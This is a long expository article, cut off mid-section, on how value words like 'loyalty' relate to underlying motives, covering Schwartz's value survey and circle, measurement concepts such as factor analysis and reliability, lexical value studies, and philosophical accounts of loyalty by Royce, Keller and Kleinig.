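# Value words and the motives behind them: what surveys, interviews and AI value measurements pick up

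## What are value words, and what might lie beneath them?

Value words are ordinary terms, such as "loyalty", "freedom", "honesty" or "learning", that people use to name what they care about. Social scientists often study them by asking people to rate how important each one is, and they treat the ratings as signs of underlying motives. A motive is whatever moves a person to act, such as affection for a friend or fear of exclusion, whether or not the person can name it. Researchers have recently begun to use the same vocabulary to describe AI systems. Motives are harder to record than value words, so what these studies can show about motives depends largely on how closely the two match.

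Suppose three people each rate loyalty 6 out of 7 in a survey. Ruth is thinking of a friend of thirty years, for whom she would do nearly anything. Karim belongs to a tight group of colleagues and dreads the day they stop inviting him. Joan has nobody particular in mind, but she thinks promises bind and that walking out on people who rely on you amounts to breaking one. Their ratings are the same, but they would act differently if circumstances changed. Ruth would turn up for her friend even if told not to bother. If Karim's group broke up, he would have nothing left to fear and might not think about his colleagues again. Joan would consider the matter closed if someone released her from a promise.

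### Values, motives, goals, norms, traits and preferences

*Values, Psychology of* (Oyserman, 2015) describes values as general principles that guide action and that people use to judge it. They don't describe what people actually do. Ruth, Karim and Joan would all think worse of someone who deserted a friend, so they share a value in this broad sense. Ruth's motive is affection, Karim's is fear and Joan's is a sense of obligation.

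A goal is more specific than a value. Ruth's goal might be to drive her friend to the hospital on Thursday, and she will have achieved it by that evening, but a value such as loyalty is never completed. According to Oyserman, a value gives the general rationale for particular goals and favours some ways of reaching them over others.

Norms belong to groups. Karim's colleagues expect nobody to criticise a member of the group in front of the boss, and they punish anyone who does. That norm would exist even if Karim privately hated it. In Oyserman's example, two societies can both value achievement and still have very different norms about what to achieve, how to achieve it, and when it is proper to try.

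A trait is a tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness as an example: someone who values kindness finds it important to be kind, while someone with the trait tends to be kind. The two often go together, and some psychologists regard values as surface expressions of traits. Traits predict later values better than values predict later traits, which supports that view. To see whether values and traits change differently, Lake and colleagues measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults, and the traits of 2,424 of them, twice, two years apart. Values that people considered more important tended to be more stable, while strong and weak traits were about equally stable. This is evidence, though not decisive, that a value rating is more than a reworded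 trait rating. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the values survey forced people to choose among items while the trait survey asked them to agree or disagree.

A preference is a ranking of options. Joan prefers staying in her job to taking a better-paid one elsewhere. Her respect for promises or her short commute could explain this. Someone who watches her choose learns her preference but has to guess the reason for it.

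These terms overlap in practice. Lake and colleagues use a definition from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies much of modern values research. Under this definition, a value already expresses a broad motivational goal. This connects values with motives in general, but it does not establish which motive the word "loyalty" expresses when Karim uses it.

### How words and motives can line up

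In the simplest case, a value word expresses a single motive. A person who says they value fun on holiday probably wants to enjoy themselves, and there is not much more to find out. A survey of value words would be easy to interpret if every word worked like this.

The motives behind a word like loyalty can vary between people, but one person can also have several at once. A woman who values health may run because she enjoys running, because her father died at fifty-five, and because she dislikes how she looks in photographs. Karim may be both fond of his colleagues and afraid of losing them. These motives can support one another or conflict, and the same word covers them in either case.

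Several words may share one motive. A man whose parents ran out of money when he was a child might tell an interviewer that he values thrift, hard work and security, and all three might come from a fear of being poor again. Researchers also group value words by motive in their instruments. Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, started from a dictionary that sorts 1,068 English words into ten value types, each standing for one motivational goal. They translated it into Chinese and asked native speakers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of the resulting 1,938 words represented its type. The average was 3.57, and Chen and Ye kept the 1,033 words that scored above it. The ratings suggest that many words fit their type only loosely.

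Some motives have no common word. Many people want to be the one others ask for help, and will go to some trouble to stay in that position. English has no value word for this wish, though a sentence can describe it, so people can't report it on a questionnaire made up of value words. Unattractive motives may be left out even when words for them exist. During translation, Chen and Ye removed words with undesirable meanings, because their theory defines values as desirable goals. They also removed words for emotions, such as "qualms". Both decisions make sense for a dictionary of values, but they mean that it could not list Karim's fear by name.

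### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have long had names for two mistakes people can make when words match things only loosely. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are different because they have different names.

Both terms come from early educational testing. American schools in the 1920s gave children tests of "intelligence" and "achievement", and some educators divided a child's achievement age by their mental age to get an "accomplishment quotient". Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, objected that the two kinds of test measured largely the same thing. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of general scholastic achievement was the same in nature as general intelligence, so any judgement about the difference between them had to rest on the remaining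 tenth. He thought it absurd to classify a whole school grade by that difference. He advised heavily discounting even unusually wide gaps, and reading a quotient of 140 as a true value between 110 and 120. He thought people treated intelligence and achievement as different things partly because the two words sound different, or in his phrase have different "jangles".

Kelley used an existing name for the opposite mistake, the "jingle" fallacy. Edward Thorndike had observed in 1904 that the term "college student" covers men and women, part-time and full-time students, and new arrivals and graduates. He quoted a Professor Aikins, who had used that name because the resemblance between the classes was merely verbal.

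Current examples are easy to find. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, point to two personality measures that both carry the label "orderliness". One includes the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything", which suggests spontaneity in one case and untidiness in the other. In the reverse direction, "I finish whatever I begin" serves as an item for both "grit" and "conscientiousness". The scale of the problem is considerable: Wulff and Mata cite a count of more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures in the American Psychological Association's test database, most of them rarely used. (A construct is the unobserved quantity that researchers want to measure, as opposed to the answers they collect.)

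Reading the three 6s for loyalty as one shared motive is a jingle fallacy. Crediting the man who grew up poor with three separate motives, one each for thrift, hard work and security, is a jangle fallacy. Both are errors of inference from words that work well enough in everyday use. According to *Beyond redundancy* (2026), psychologists have paid more attention to jangle than to jingle because standard statistical tools can show that two constructs are redundant. A researcher can compare ratings for thrift with ratings for security, but can't separate the loyalty ratings by motive using those ratings alone.

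### Correlation, factor analysis, reliability and validity

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At +1 they rise together in a straight line, at −1 one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation. Kelley uses an illustrative class of 36 pupils whose reading and computation scores correlate at 0.60. Good readers in such a class tend to be good at computation, but there are many exceptions. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, which here is 36%.

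Factor analysis starts from the correlations among many questions, or items. The researcher supposes that a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, produce the answers, and then estimates how strongly each item depends on each factor. With a single factor the model is

answer = loading × factor + remainder,

where the loading expresses the strength of the dependence and the remainder covers everything peculiar to that item. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. The researcher checks whether such predictions hold across all the pairs, and if they do, one factor is enough to account for the correlations.

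Researchers choose the factor's name themselves, because the calculation does not supply one. Suppose people who favour keeping a friend's secrets also tend to favour defending colleagues and sticking with a losing team. One researcher might call the common factor "loyalty" and another "conformity". Borsboom and Molenaar (2015) explain in *Psychometrics* that models of this kind usually contain a stand-in for the psychological construct but no psychological theory.

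Some questionnaire items may also correlate because they mean nearly the same thing. Liu (2026), in *What are we really measuring?*, reviews studies in which algorithms that had learned only which words occur together reproduced much of the pattern in people's questionnaire answers. Liu argues more broadly that many scales measure familiarity with language instead of psychological states, but this evidence does not establish that. People write the texts from which the algorithms learn, and words may occur together in those texts because the corresponding feelings occur together in people. The finding does not by itself make a scale invalid, as Liu accepts, but it weakens any direct inference from a clear factor to a motive.

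Reliability is consistency. A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result for people who have the same standing on whatever it measures, under the same conditions. The formal definition is a ratio of variances, where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores.

If the observed scores have a variance of 10 and 8 of that reflects real differences between people, reliability is 0.8. Researchers estimate it by correlating two halves of a test, checking how well the items correlate with one another, or giving the test twice. Reliability depends on who takes the test. Kelley reports a reliability of 0.80 for one reading test among 500 twelve-year-olds and 0.57 for the same test among 75 pupils in the seventh and eighth grades.

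In the textbook definition, a test is valid if it measures what it should. But Borsboom and Molenaar report that psychologists have no accepted method for establishing validity and don't agree on what the term refers to. Some theorists apply it to tests, others to the interpretations or uses of test scores. The loyalty example supports applying it to interpretations. If Ruth, Karim and Joan each answered 6 every month for a year, the rating would be highly reliable. It might also be a valid measure of how important they consider loyalty, but as a measure of affection for friends it would be wrong about two of them.

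### Three things that researchers call "underlying"

When researchers write about the structure underlying a set of value words, they may mean a pattern of correlations across many people, a motive inside one person, or a criterion a person uses to make choices. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

Oyserman reports that in Schwartz's data, mostly from teachers and college students in 20 countries, the words "honest", "forgiving" and "helpful" cluster together under the heading of benevolence. This correlation across a population would hold if everyone who rated the words highly acted from kindness. It could also hold if half of them acted from kindness and half from a wish to be well thought of, as long as each motive raised all three ratings together.

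A relation that holds across people can fail, or even reverse, within one person. People who rate loyalty highly may also tend to rate honesty highly, but the two conflict when Ruth's friend asks her to lie to a husband. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) describes a real case from work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples. Across individuals, fear and avoidance correlated only positively, meaning that more fearful people avoided more. When the researchers followed single individuals over time, one subgroup showed no correlation, and a few people showed a negative one, meaning that they were more likely to approach a situation when afraid. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* (2025) raises the general objection that inferring what happens in individuals from sample statistics requires assuming ergodicity, which is roughly the condition that variation among many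 people at one time has the same structure as variation in one person over time.

For values, the evidence on whether group and individual patterns agree is mixed. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) repeatedly questioned 374 people during their daily lives and collected data on 13,873 acts. The values involved showed the pattern of compatibility and conflict that Schwartz's theory predicts, but only for acts that people had chosen freely. The order of importance also differed substantially from the order in people's general ratings, which suggests that the situation matters more in the moment than a person's overall priorities do. In *Between- and within-person structures of value traits and value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021) compared the structures of general and momentary ratings, analysing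 each both between people and within them. All four structures resembled the theory to some degree but also deviated from it, and the researchers concluded that each needs its own interpretation.

Even a pattern within one person is not enough to identify a motive. Karim's loyalty and his attendance at Friday drinks could rise and fall together for years without showing whether he goes out of fear or affection.

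A criterion is what a person considers when deciding. Joan considers what she promised. Karim might do the same because he has noticed that his colleagues drop people who break their word. He would then share Joan's criterion but not her motive. Ruth's motive might stay the same while her criterion changes. Out of the same affection, she might decide one week by what would comfort her friend and the next by what her friend needs to hear. An interviewer can write such criteria down, for instance on a values card, a short record of what someone attends to when choosing by a value. To identify a criterion, the interviewer has to find out which facts would change the decision. Identifying the motive also requires asking what would make the person stop caring about those facts.

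## How do surveys get from value words to motives?

Researchers who survey thousands of people ask them to rate many value words, then look for motives in how the ratings correlate. They do this because they cannot ask each person what would make them stop caring about a friend or a promise. The most widely used method comes from Schwartz, who developed it from an earlier survey by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach.

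### From a ranked list to a portrait

Rokeach asked people to rank two lists of 18 values by importance. One list named states of affairs that a person might want, such as salvation or world peace. The other named ways to behave, such as being honest or logical. Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of value there are. According to *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), Rokeach gathered values from earlier writings, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. He then kept 36 that differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible. He later concluded that a smaller number of factors was unlikely to replace the 36. One would expect this result, because he had already removed the words that correlated.

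Ranking 18 values implies 153 pairwise comparisons, and few people have ever weighed, say, health against social order. Schwartz switched to ratings, which allow ties and longer lists and let people reject a value altogether. He also thought ratings were closer to how people choose, though Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagreed in the same journal issue. The drawback of ratings is that respondents can call every value important.

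The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 words or phrases (57 in later versions), each with a short gloss, such as "SOCIAL JUSTICE (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents first pick out the values that matter most and least to them, to fix the ends of the scale. They then rate every item as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The glosses remove some ambiguity. The one for "loyal" mentions being faithful to friends, which makes people less likely to think of a country or a football club. But Ruth and Karim could both accept that gloss and still have different reasons for being faithful.

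People with little schooling found the abstract words hard to rate, so Schwartz also wrote a questionnaire that never mentions values and instead uses short portraits of people. One portrait in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) says that "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and that he has an original way of doing things. Respondents tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". If they answer toward the "very much like me" end, the researcher infers that they value self-direction. Schwartz simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel could follow it. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 portraits.

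Rating abstract words assumes that people have already put their values into words and can report them accurately, as Schwartz (2021) points out in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*. A portrait assumes only that they can recognise their values in someone else. When Israeli students completed both formats, their scores for the same value correlated moderately, at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity. Unreliable measurement explains some of the disagreement, since the internal consistency of the conformity portraits was only 0.48. Even so, a student who came out as a conformist on one questionnaire often did not on the other. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of instruments in international use, found that the portrait questionnaires performed best among the Schwartz measures.

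### From ratings to a map

Suppose one respondent rates four words 7, 6, 6 and 5, and another rates them 4, 3, 3 and 2. They may have the same priorities but use the scale differently. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their answers, which gives both people +1, 0, 0 and −1. (In a real survey the average covers every item.) More often, researchers leave the ratings alone and control for the average statistically. Either way they lose some information, because a person who cares intensely about everything comes out the same as one who is lukewarm about everything. Schwartz accepts this because he thinks the relative importance of competing values guides action.

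He recommends the correction for comparing people or groups. It matters less for mapping the values, because the map depends on the relative sizes of the correlations, and a general habit of rating high tends to raise them all together.

Researchers then correlate the items. Suppose 300 people have rated a long list of values, including helpful, loyal, obedient and wealth. The invented correlations below run from the closest pair among these four to the most opposed.

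| Pair | Correlation | Distance on the map |
|---|---|---|
| helpful and loyal | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| loyal and obedient | 0.35 | 2.2 |
| helpful and obedient | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| obedient and wealth | −0.20 | 4.1 |
| helpful and wealth | −0.40 | 4.5 |
| loyal and wealth | −0.45 | 5.1 |

Multidimensional scaling turns such correlations into a map. A computer program searches for an arrangement of points in which higher correlations correspond to shorter distances. In the version that Schwartz used, only the order has to match, so the pair with the highest correlation should be closest together, the pair with the next highest second closest, and so on. Placing helpful at (0, 0), loyal at (1, 1), obedient at (3, 0) and wealth at (2, −4) achieves this, as the last column shows. The four words could not be placed on a single line with their distances in the right order. Helpful and obedient are further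 from each other than either is from loyal, so loyal would have to lie between them. Wealth would then be further from one of them than from loyal, but it has to be further from loyal than from either of them.

Only the distances between items matter, so rotating or flipping the whole map doesn't change what it shows. Schwartz's 56 items form 1,540 pairs. A flat map can hardly put the distances for all of these pairs in the right order, so the program returns the closest fit it can find.

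Finally, the researcher draws boundaries on the map. Schwartz had decided in advance which type of motive each word should express, and he checked whether lines could separate the types. He generally counted a region as confirming a type if he had expected at least 70% of its words to be there. Two or more judges also looked for meaningful groups that nobody had predicted. In the small example, a researcher who expected helpful and loyal to express benevolence could draw a line around them, leaving obedient outside in conformity and wealth far away in power. The researcher could also draw a line around loyal and obedient, and the only evidence against doing so in these data is the difference between 0.50 and 0.35. The names of the regions come from the researcher's theory, just as the names of factors do.

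### Ten types on one continuum

Schwartz derived his types from three universal requirements: individuals must meet their biological needs, people must coordinate with one another, and groups must survive. Conformity, for instance, serves coordination and group survival, because both require people to restrain impulses that would hurt others. He matched a word to a type if acting on the word promotes the type's central goal. "Loyal" belongs to benevolence, for example, because standing by friends is good for them.

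The table lists the ten types in their order around the circle, so the last type is next to the first. The final column shows how Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) divided them further in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*.

| Value type | Central goal | Some of its words | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | thinking and acting independently | creativity, freedom, curious | thought; action |
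| Universalism | the good of all people and of nature | equality, social justice | tolerance; concern; nature |
| Benevolence | the good of people one sees often | helpful, honest, loyal | dependability; caring |
| Conformity | not upsetting others or breaking norms | obedient, politeness | interpersonal; rules |
| Tradition | keeping to inherited customs and beliefs | devout, humble | tradition |
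| Security | safety and stability | family security, social order | societal; personal |
| Power | status and control | authority, wealth | resources; dominance |
| Achievement | success by society's standards | ambitious, successful | achievement |
| Hedonism | pleasure | pleasure, enjoying life | hedonism |
| Stimulation | excitement and novelty | daring, a varied life | stimulation |

That makes 17 narrower values. The other two are humility and face, the wish to protect one's public image. Humility lies between benevolence and the conformity and tradition values, and face lies between security and power.

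Types with compatible goals lie side by side on the circle, and types with conflicting goals lie across from each other. Striving for personal success tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies opposite benevolence. Schwartz sums up the oppositions in two broad contrasts. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

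Schwartz thinks that motives shade into one another around the circle, as colours do around a colour wheel, and that the boundaries between types are not real divisions. In 1992 he called his own way of dividing the circle "arbitrary". Neighbouring types therefore overlap. Power and achievement both involve a concern with social superiority, and benevolence and conformity both call for behaviour that maintains close relationships. On this view, a value word is better described by its position on the circle than by its type, and a word near a boundary expresses something of both neighbours. This also makes the theory harder to refute, because a word that lands in the region next to the expected one is consistent with a continuum, although a word that repeatedly landed on the far side of the circle would be a real problem for the theory.

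The 2012 revision shows how much judgement goes into placing a word. Schwartz and colleagues looked for subgroups within the ten types on maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They then tested a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries and found support for distinguishing all 19 values. On the older maps of the word survey, "loyal" and "responsible" lay apart from "helpful", "honest" and "forgiving" and nearer to conformity, which suggested a separate value, dependability. But in the circle they proposed, the researchers put dependability on the other side of benevolence, towards self-direction, because they thought being someone others can rely on requires active self-confidence.

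### How steady the words are

For his 1994 article, Schwartz drew a separate map for each of 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly samples of teachers or students. The contrast between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the samples, and the contrast between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. All ten types formed separate regions in only 29% of the samples, although in 84% every type was either separate or merged with a neighbour. The types matched the predicted order somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

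Some words fell in the same region much more consistently than others. "Helpful" fell in the benevolence region in 98% of the samples. "Loyal" fell there in 82% and in neighbouring regions in another 12%. "Self-respect" fell in achievement, its most common region, in only 36%.

Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, analyzed 88 samples from 40 countries and found that 44 words had a highly consistent meaning across cultures. In the average sample, about 16% of the words (roughly nine out of 56) fell outside their usual type, which could reflect a different meaning in that culture or chance. To separate the two, Schwartz and Sagiv used people who had taken the survey twice and samples split in half at random. Two random halves of the same group share a culture, so culture is an unlikely explanation when a word falls outside its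 usual type in only one half. They attributed about two thirds of the misplaced words to unreliable measurement and one third to culture, which works out to only about three words with a distinctive local meaning in a typical sample.

Schwartz infers the meaning of a word from its correlations with all the other words. If "loyal" correlates with the same words in Finland and Japan, it counts as having the same meaning in both, even if Finns and Japanese have quite different acts of loyalty in mind.

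Schwartz uses 46 items to score the ten types. Respondents also rate eleven of the original 56 items that do not count towards any score: social recognition, intelligent, self-respect, inner harmony, true friendship, a spiritual life, mature love, meaning in life, detachment, healthy and sense of belonging. Each had appeared in its usual region in fewer than three quarters of the 1994 samples, and Schwartz argues that only words with similar meanings across cultures should be used to compare them. Some of the spiritual words had also been candidates for an eleventh type, which he abandoned because it formed a region in only 42% of the samples. In later data, "healthy" still lay far from the other security words in 45% of 255 samples, which is not very surprising because people can value health for many motives.

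Leaving these words out makes sense for comparing countries. But friendship, love, health and meaning are important concerns, and their motives were among the hardest to identify from the survey. Schwartz had also favoured words with a clear motivational goal when he first drew up his list. The share of words with consistent motives, 44 out of 56, is therefore probably too high an estimate for value words in general.

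Schwartz reports that all ten value types were distinct in 80% of samples that answered the revised portrait questionnaire, against 30% for the word survey. Describing a particular wish may well leave less room for interpretation than naming a value. But part of the improvement comes from the new questionnaire having three closely related sentences for each narrow value, since people tend to give similar answers to similar sentences.

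### Starting from the dictionary

People who choose their own words go well beyond any of these lists. The Finns in *Exploring Associations Between the Self-Reported Values, Well-Being, and Health Behaviors* described their values with 23,552 different terms, including misspellings. The researchers kept the 723 that appeared at least 50 times and merged synonyms such as "buddies" and "good friends", leaving 472 terms. Many of these had no counterpart among Schwartz's items.

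In the lexical approach, researchers collect the value words in a language's dictionary, ask speakers to rate them, and use statistics to group them by those ratings. The approach rests on an idea from personality research, that people develop words for whatever matters to them. Renner applied it to German in *A German value questionnaire developed on a lexical basis* (2003), and De Raad and Van Oudenhoven applied it to Dutch in 2008. One of the Dutch factors partly concerned aesthetics, which Schwartz's survey covers only with "a world of beauty". Results from Estonia are more favourable to Schwartz. Borg, Dobewall and Aavik found his circle in answers to an Estonian inventory that was developed with the lexical approach, independently of his theory.

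In 2016 De Raad and colleagues compared the value vocabularies of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They used the same 139 items in each country to measure five components, or groupings of words: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. They argued that a list based on theory can give too much weight to some values, such as security, and too little to others, such as aesthetics. They also thought that Schwartz's framework was too fixed to capture what is particular to a culture.

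Schwartz (2017), in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, replied that the puzzle was why security was missing from their results. People put safety first when they feel even moderately threatened, yet the only word directly about security ranked 43rd in a component about competence and self-realisation. He had also invited researchers in 20 countries to add missing values to his survey, and none had mentioned aesthetics. This is weak evidence about ordinary speakers, since researchers may not notice the same gaps as other people. De Raad's own analysis provides stronger evidence, because the word "aesthetics" grouped with comfort, consumption and sexuality rather than with other words about beauty.

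Schwartz also doubted that the lexical method avoids selection by researchers, as it is meant to. To find items common to three languages, De Raad and colleagues had to drop most of the vocabulary unique to each, so they too ended up with a selection made by researchers. He added that their components were mixtures and hard to interpret. Pleasure and virtue, for example, did not emerge as distinct groups in a larger analysis of the same vocabularies. His comparison of the three countries' rankings on each component with older international rankings was less convincing. Virtue and pleasure each matched one of his own cultural dimensions perfectly, and the other three components did not fit the older rankings. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a perfect match has a one in six chance of occurring by luck.

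Schwartz answered the charge that his framework is fixed by distinguishing the list of words from the circle. Languages may have different value words, and researchers may divide the circle into four, ten or 19 parts. The theory requires only that the words people use fall into a circle according to which motives are compatible and which conflict. Schwartz also recognised groups resembling power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation at a more detailed stage of De Raad's analysis. De Raad and colleagues could reply that they had already arranged Dutch and Spanish values in circles that differed from his. Schwartz suggested that differences in methods and in the choice of words might explain the mismatch, but nobody has settled how much of it they explain. Both sides group words by how people's ratings correlate, so a fuller vocabulary would not by itself reveal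 that Ruth and Karim have different motives.

### What a stable map can show about motives

The maps from different countries are far too similar for chance to explain. The similarity could come from language, because people know that "obedient" and "daring" suggest conflicting aims and may rate the words accordingly, as Liu's argument about questionnaires would suggest. But the ratings also correlate with behaviour, including voting, choice of medical specialty and environmental behaviour. Religiosity has its highest correlation with tradition, and the correlations usually fall steadily in both directions around the circle until they reach hedonism. Shared knowledge of what words mean would not easily produce this pattern, so the circle probably does reflect something about what motivates people.

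Identifying what motivates a particular person is a bigger step, and Schwartz's rule for matching words to types does not require it. He assigns "loyal" to benevolence because loyal acts benefit friends, and Karim's acts benefit his colleagues, whatever his reasons.

The correlations don't settle the matter either, as adding a second factor to the one-factor model makes plain. Suppose that people's ratings of "helpful" and "loyal" both depend on affection for friends and on fear of exclusion:

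rating = *a* × affection + *f* × fear + remainder.

The correlation between the two ratings is *a*² + *f*² if the weights are the same for both words, affection is unrelated to fear, and the other assumptions of the one-factor model hold. The correlation of 0.50 in the invented table could come from affection alone (*a*² = 0.5, *f*² = 0), from fear alone (*a*² = 0, *f*² = 0.5), or from any mixture that adds up to 0.5.

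The other words on the map help a little in identifying the motive. Fear of exclusion would presumably also raise people's ratings of "obedient", so the more a population's loyalty depends on fear, the closer "loyal" should be to conformity. But if "loyal" fell halfway between benevolence and conformity, the map would not show whether most people have both motives or half have one and half have the other.

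Schwartz raises a similar objection to other people's surveys. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart inferred values from the goals that people chose for their country, such as protecting freedom of speech. Schwartz notes that a tolerant person might choose this goal, but so might an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. In Israel, he found that the people keenest on giving citizens more say in government were those who valued conformity, security and tradition, possibly because they hated the government's policies at the time. He therefore asked about values directly instead of inferring them from political opinions. This leaves a similar problem, because several motives can lie behind one value. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, which classifies motives themselves, gives an example from an older value scheme. The scheme's category for secure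 and satisfying relationships includes mature love, true friendship and acceptance by others, and it combines motives from at least five separate clusters.

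## Is loyalty one motive or several?

Philosophers disagree over whether loyalty requires a particular motive. In *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908), the American philosopher Josiah Royce defined it as "the willing and practical and thoroughgoing devotion of a person to a cause". A loyal person has a cause, chooses it or at least approves of it, and serves it steadily. Royce's examples include a patriot, a martyr and a captain who is the last to leave a sinking ship. He thought that loyal people love their cause, but that neither love alone nor serving a cause for private advantage amounts to loyalty. He also denied that anyone can be loyal to an individual as such. In his view, lovers are loyal to their union, which is something more than either of them.

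Simon Keller gives feeling a larger role in *The Limits of Loyalty* (2007). He begins his opening chapter, *What is loyalty?*, by observing that people can be loyal to both a spouse and a football team, though they probably feel and act quite differently towards each. On Keller's definition, which John Kleinig quotes in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, to be loyal is to take something's side from a certain sort of motive. The motive must be partly emotional, it must be a response to the thing itself, and it must refer to a special relationship that the person believes they have with it. In this sense, a voter might be loyal to a party if she backs it because it is her party, but not if she backs it because she prefers its tax policy.

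Keller argues that loyalty as such is neither a value nor a virtue. People can be loyal to inherently objectionable causes, and he sees nothing intrinsically valuable in a Nazi's loyalty. He thinks people can have whatever is good about loyalty without valuing loyalty itself. He is not sure he would want his child to have loyalty as a character trait, because it suggests someone undiscriminating. He does believe that people need loyal relationships, and in his *Conclusion* he explains this need through the various reasons it is good to have friends, close family ties or a favourite team. If he is right, a general rating of loyalty combines attachments that people value for different reasons.

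Kleinig, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Loyalty*, thinks loyalty is primarily a matter of conduct, with emotion optional. In his account, loyal people persevere in an association that they value for its own sake, even when this is costly and self-interest tempts them to leave. Strong feelings usually accompany this, but someone can side with a friend because of the friendship without feeling much at the time. Kleinig regards loyalty as the same kind of virtue as courage or sincerity. These virtues help people carry out their good intentions, and they remain virtues even though people sometimes put them to bad use.

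### A lawyer, a fan, a frightened friend and a Nazi

A defence lawyer may dislike her client and still work hard for him. Kleinig accepts this as an unsentimental kind of loyalty. He traces it to the purposes of the profession, such as making an adversarial legal system work, which he thinks a lawyer deliberately commits herself to. Keller's definition appears to exclude her, because she feels no emotional pull towards the client and would do the same for anyone who hired her. Royce could call her loyal to the cause of justice, and to the client only through it. Kleinig, too, thinks her ultimate commitment is to the profession's shared purpose, so "loyal to her client" may not be the right description.

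The football fan is an easy case for Keller, since fans take their team's side with feeling and because it is theirs. Kleinig would presumably ask whether the fan still supported the team after it was relegated. Royce describes a devotion that is ready to live or die as the cause directs, which is more than most fans would give. Fans also have different motives. One woman may love a club because her father took her there as a child, while her neighbour mostly enjoys the company and would switch to rugby if his friends did. Keller's definition covers her but probably not him, because his attachment is to his friends rather than the club.

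If Karim stays with his colleagues only because he fears exclusion, he is not loyal on any of the three accounts. He is seeking his own advantage, which Royce rules out. Fear is an emotion, but Keller's definition requires a response to the colleagues themselves, and Karim is responding to what might happen to him. Kleinig's definition excludes him because he does not value the group for its own sake. His conduct may still look exactly like perseverance, as long as he fears exclusion more than the hardships of staying. Kleinig also allows that people may join a group for what they get out of it and later value it for its own sake, so Karim could become loyal without acting any differently.

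All three philosophers accept that a member of an evil movement can be loyal to it. Royce thought that a cause is evil if it survives by destroying other people's loyalties, as a pirate ship or a feuding family does, and he urged people to choose causes that increase loyalty in the world. Kleinig agrees that loyalty can aggravate the harm a Nazi does. But he imagines a Nazi who disloyally lets Jews escape in return for bribes, and considers him doubly deficient, because he is both self-serving and poor at forming close bonds. The dispute with Keller is about whether such loyalty has any worth, not about whether the loyal Nazi's motive differs from that of other loyal people, and he too could rate loyalty 6 out of 7.

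The accounts also raise doubts about whether Joan and Ruth act from loyalty. Joan has nobody particular in mind, and Kleinig leans towards reserving "loyalty" for attachments to people and groups. A commitment to principles can be called integrity. Some philosophers hold that loyalty always involves refusing to switch to a rival, and they could argue that Ruth's sacrifices for her friend show love instead. Kleinig answers that love and loyalty often overlap. A strict philosopher could therefore describe Ruth's motive more exactly as love, Karim's as fear and Joan's as integrity, but people who answer a survey need not make these distinctions.

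### Friends, groups and promises

Psychologists who measure loyalty define it in different ways. Schwartz places it under benevolence, which is concern for people one sees often. Moral foundations theory, which divides morality into domains such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority, treats loyalty mainly as commitment to a group. Its proponents explain loyalty by the recurring need to form and maintain coalitions, and name patriotism and self-sacrifice for the group as its key virtues. They trace concern for one's own children to the separate domain of care. A standard set of short stories for testing the theory includes 15 about disloyalty, and in 13 of them someone acts against a formal institution such as a country, a school or a sports team.

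A researcher who follows Schwartz would therefore take a high rating as a sign of care for friends, while one who follows moral foundations theory would take it as a sign of attachment to a group. Some researchers combine the two. Researchers wrote a six-statement loyalty scale for *Cognitive abstraction increases prosociality when loyalty is valued lowly*. Its statements include that betraying friends is wrong, that people should not let down their groups, and that keeping promises is important whatever the circumstances. These come close to the concerns of Ruth, Karim and Joan, and the scale adds them into one score. Its internal consistency was a modest 0.68, so people who agreed strongly with one statement often agreed less strongly with another.

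### What people in Colombia and the United States associate with loyalty

In *Loyalty from a personal point of view*, Murray, Carmona and colleagues (2024) asked ordinary people what they associate with the word "loyalty", in seven studies with 1,984 participants in Colombia and the United States. They used a method from research on categories. It assumes that people recognise a bird, for example, by comparing it with typical features such as wings and a beak, and that some features are better evidence than others.

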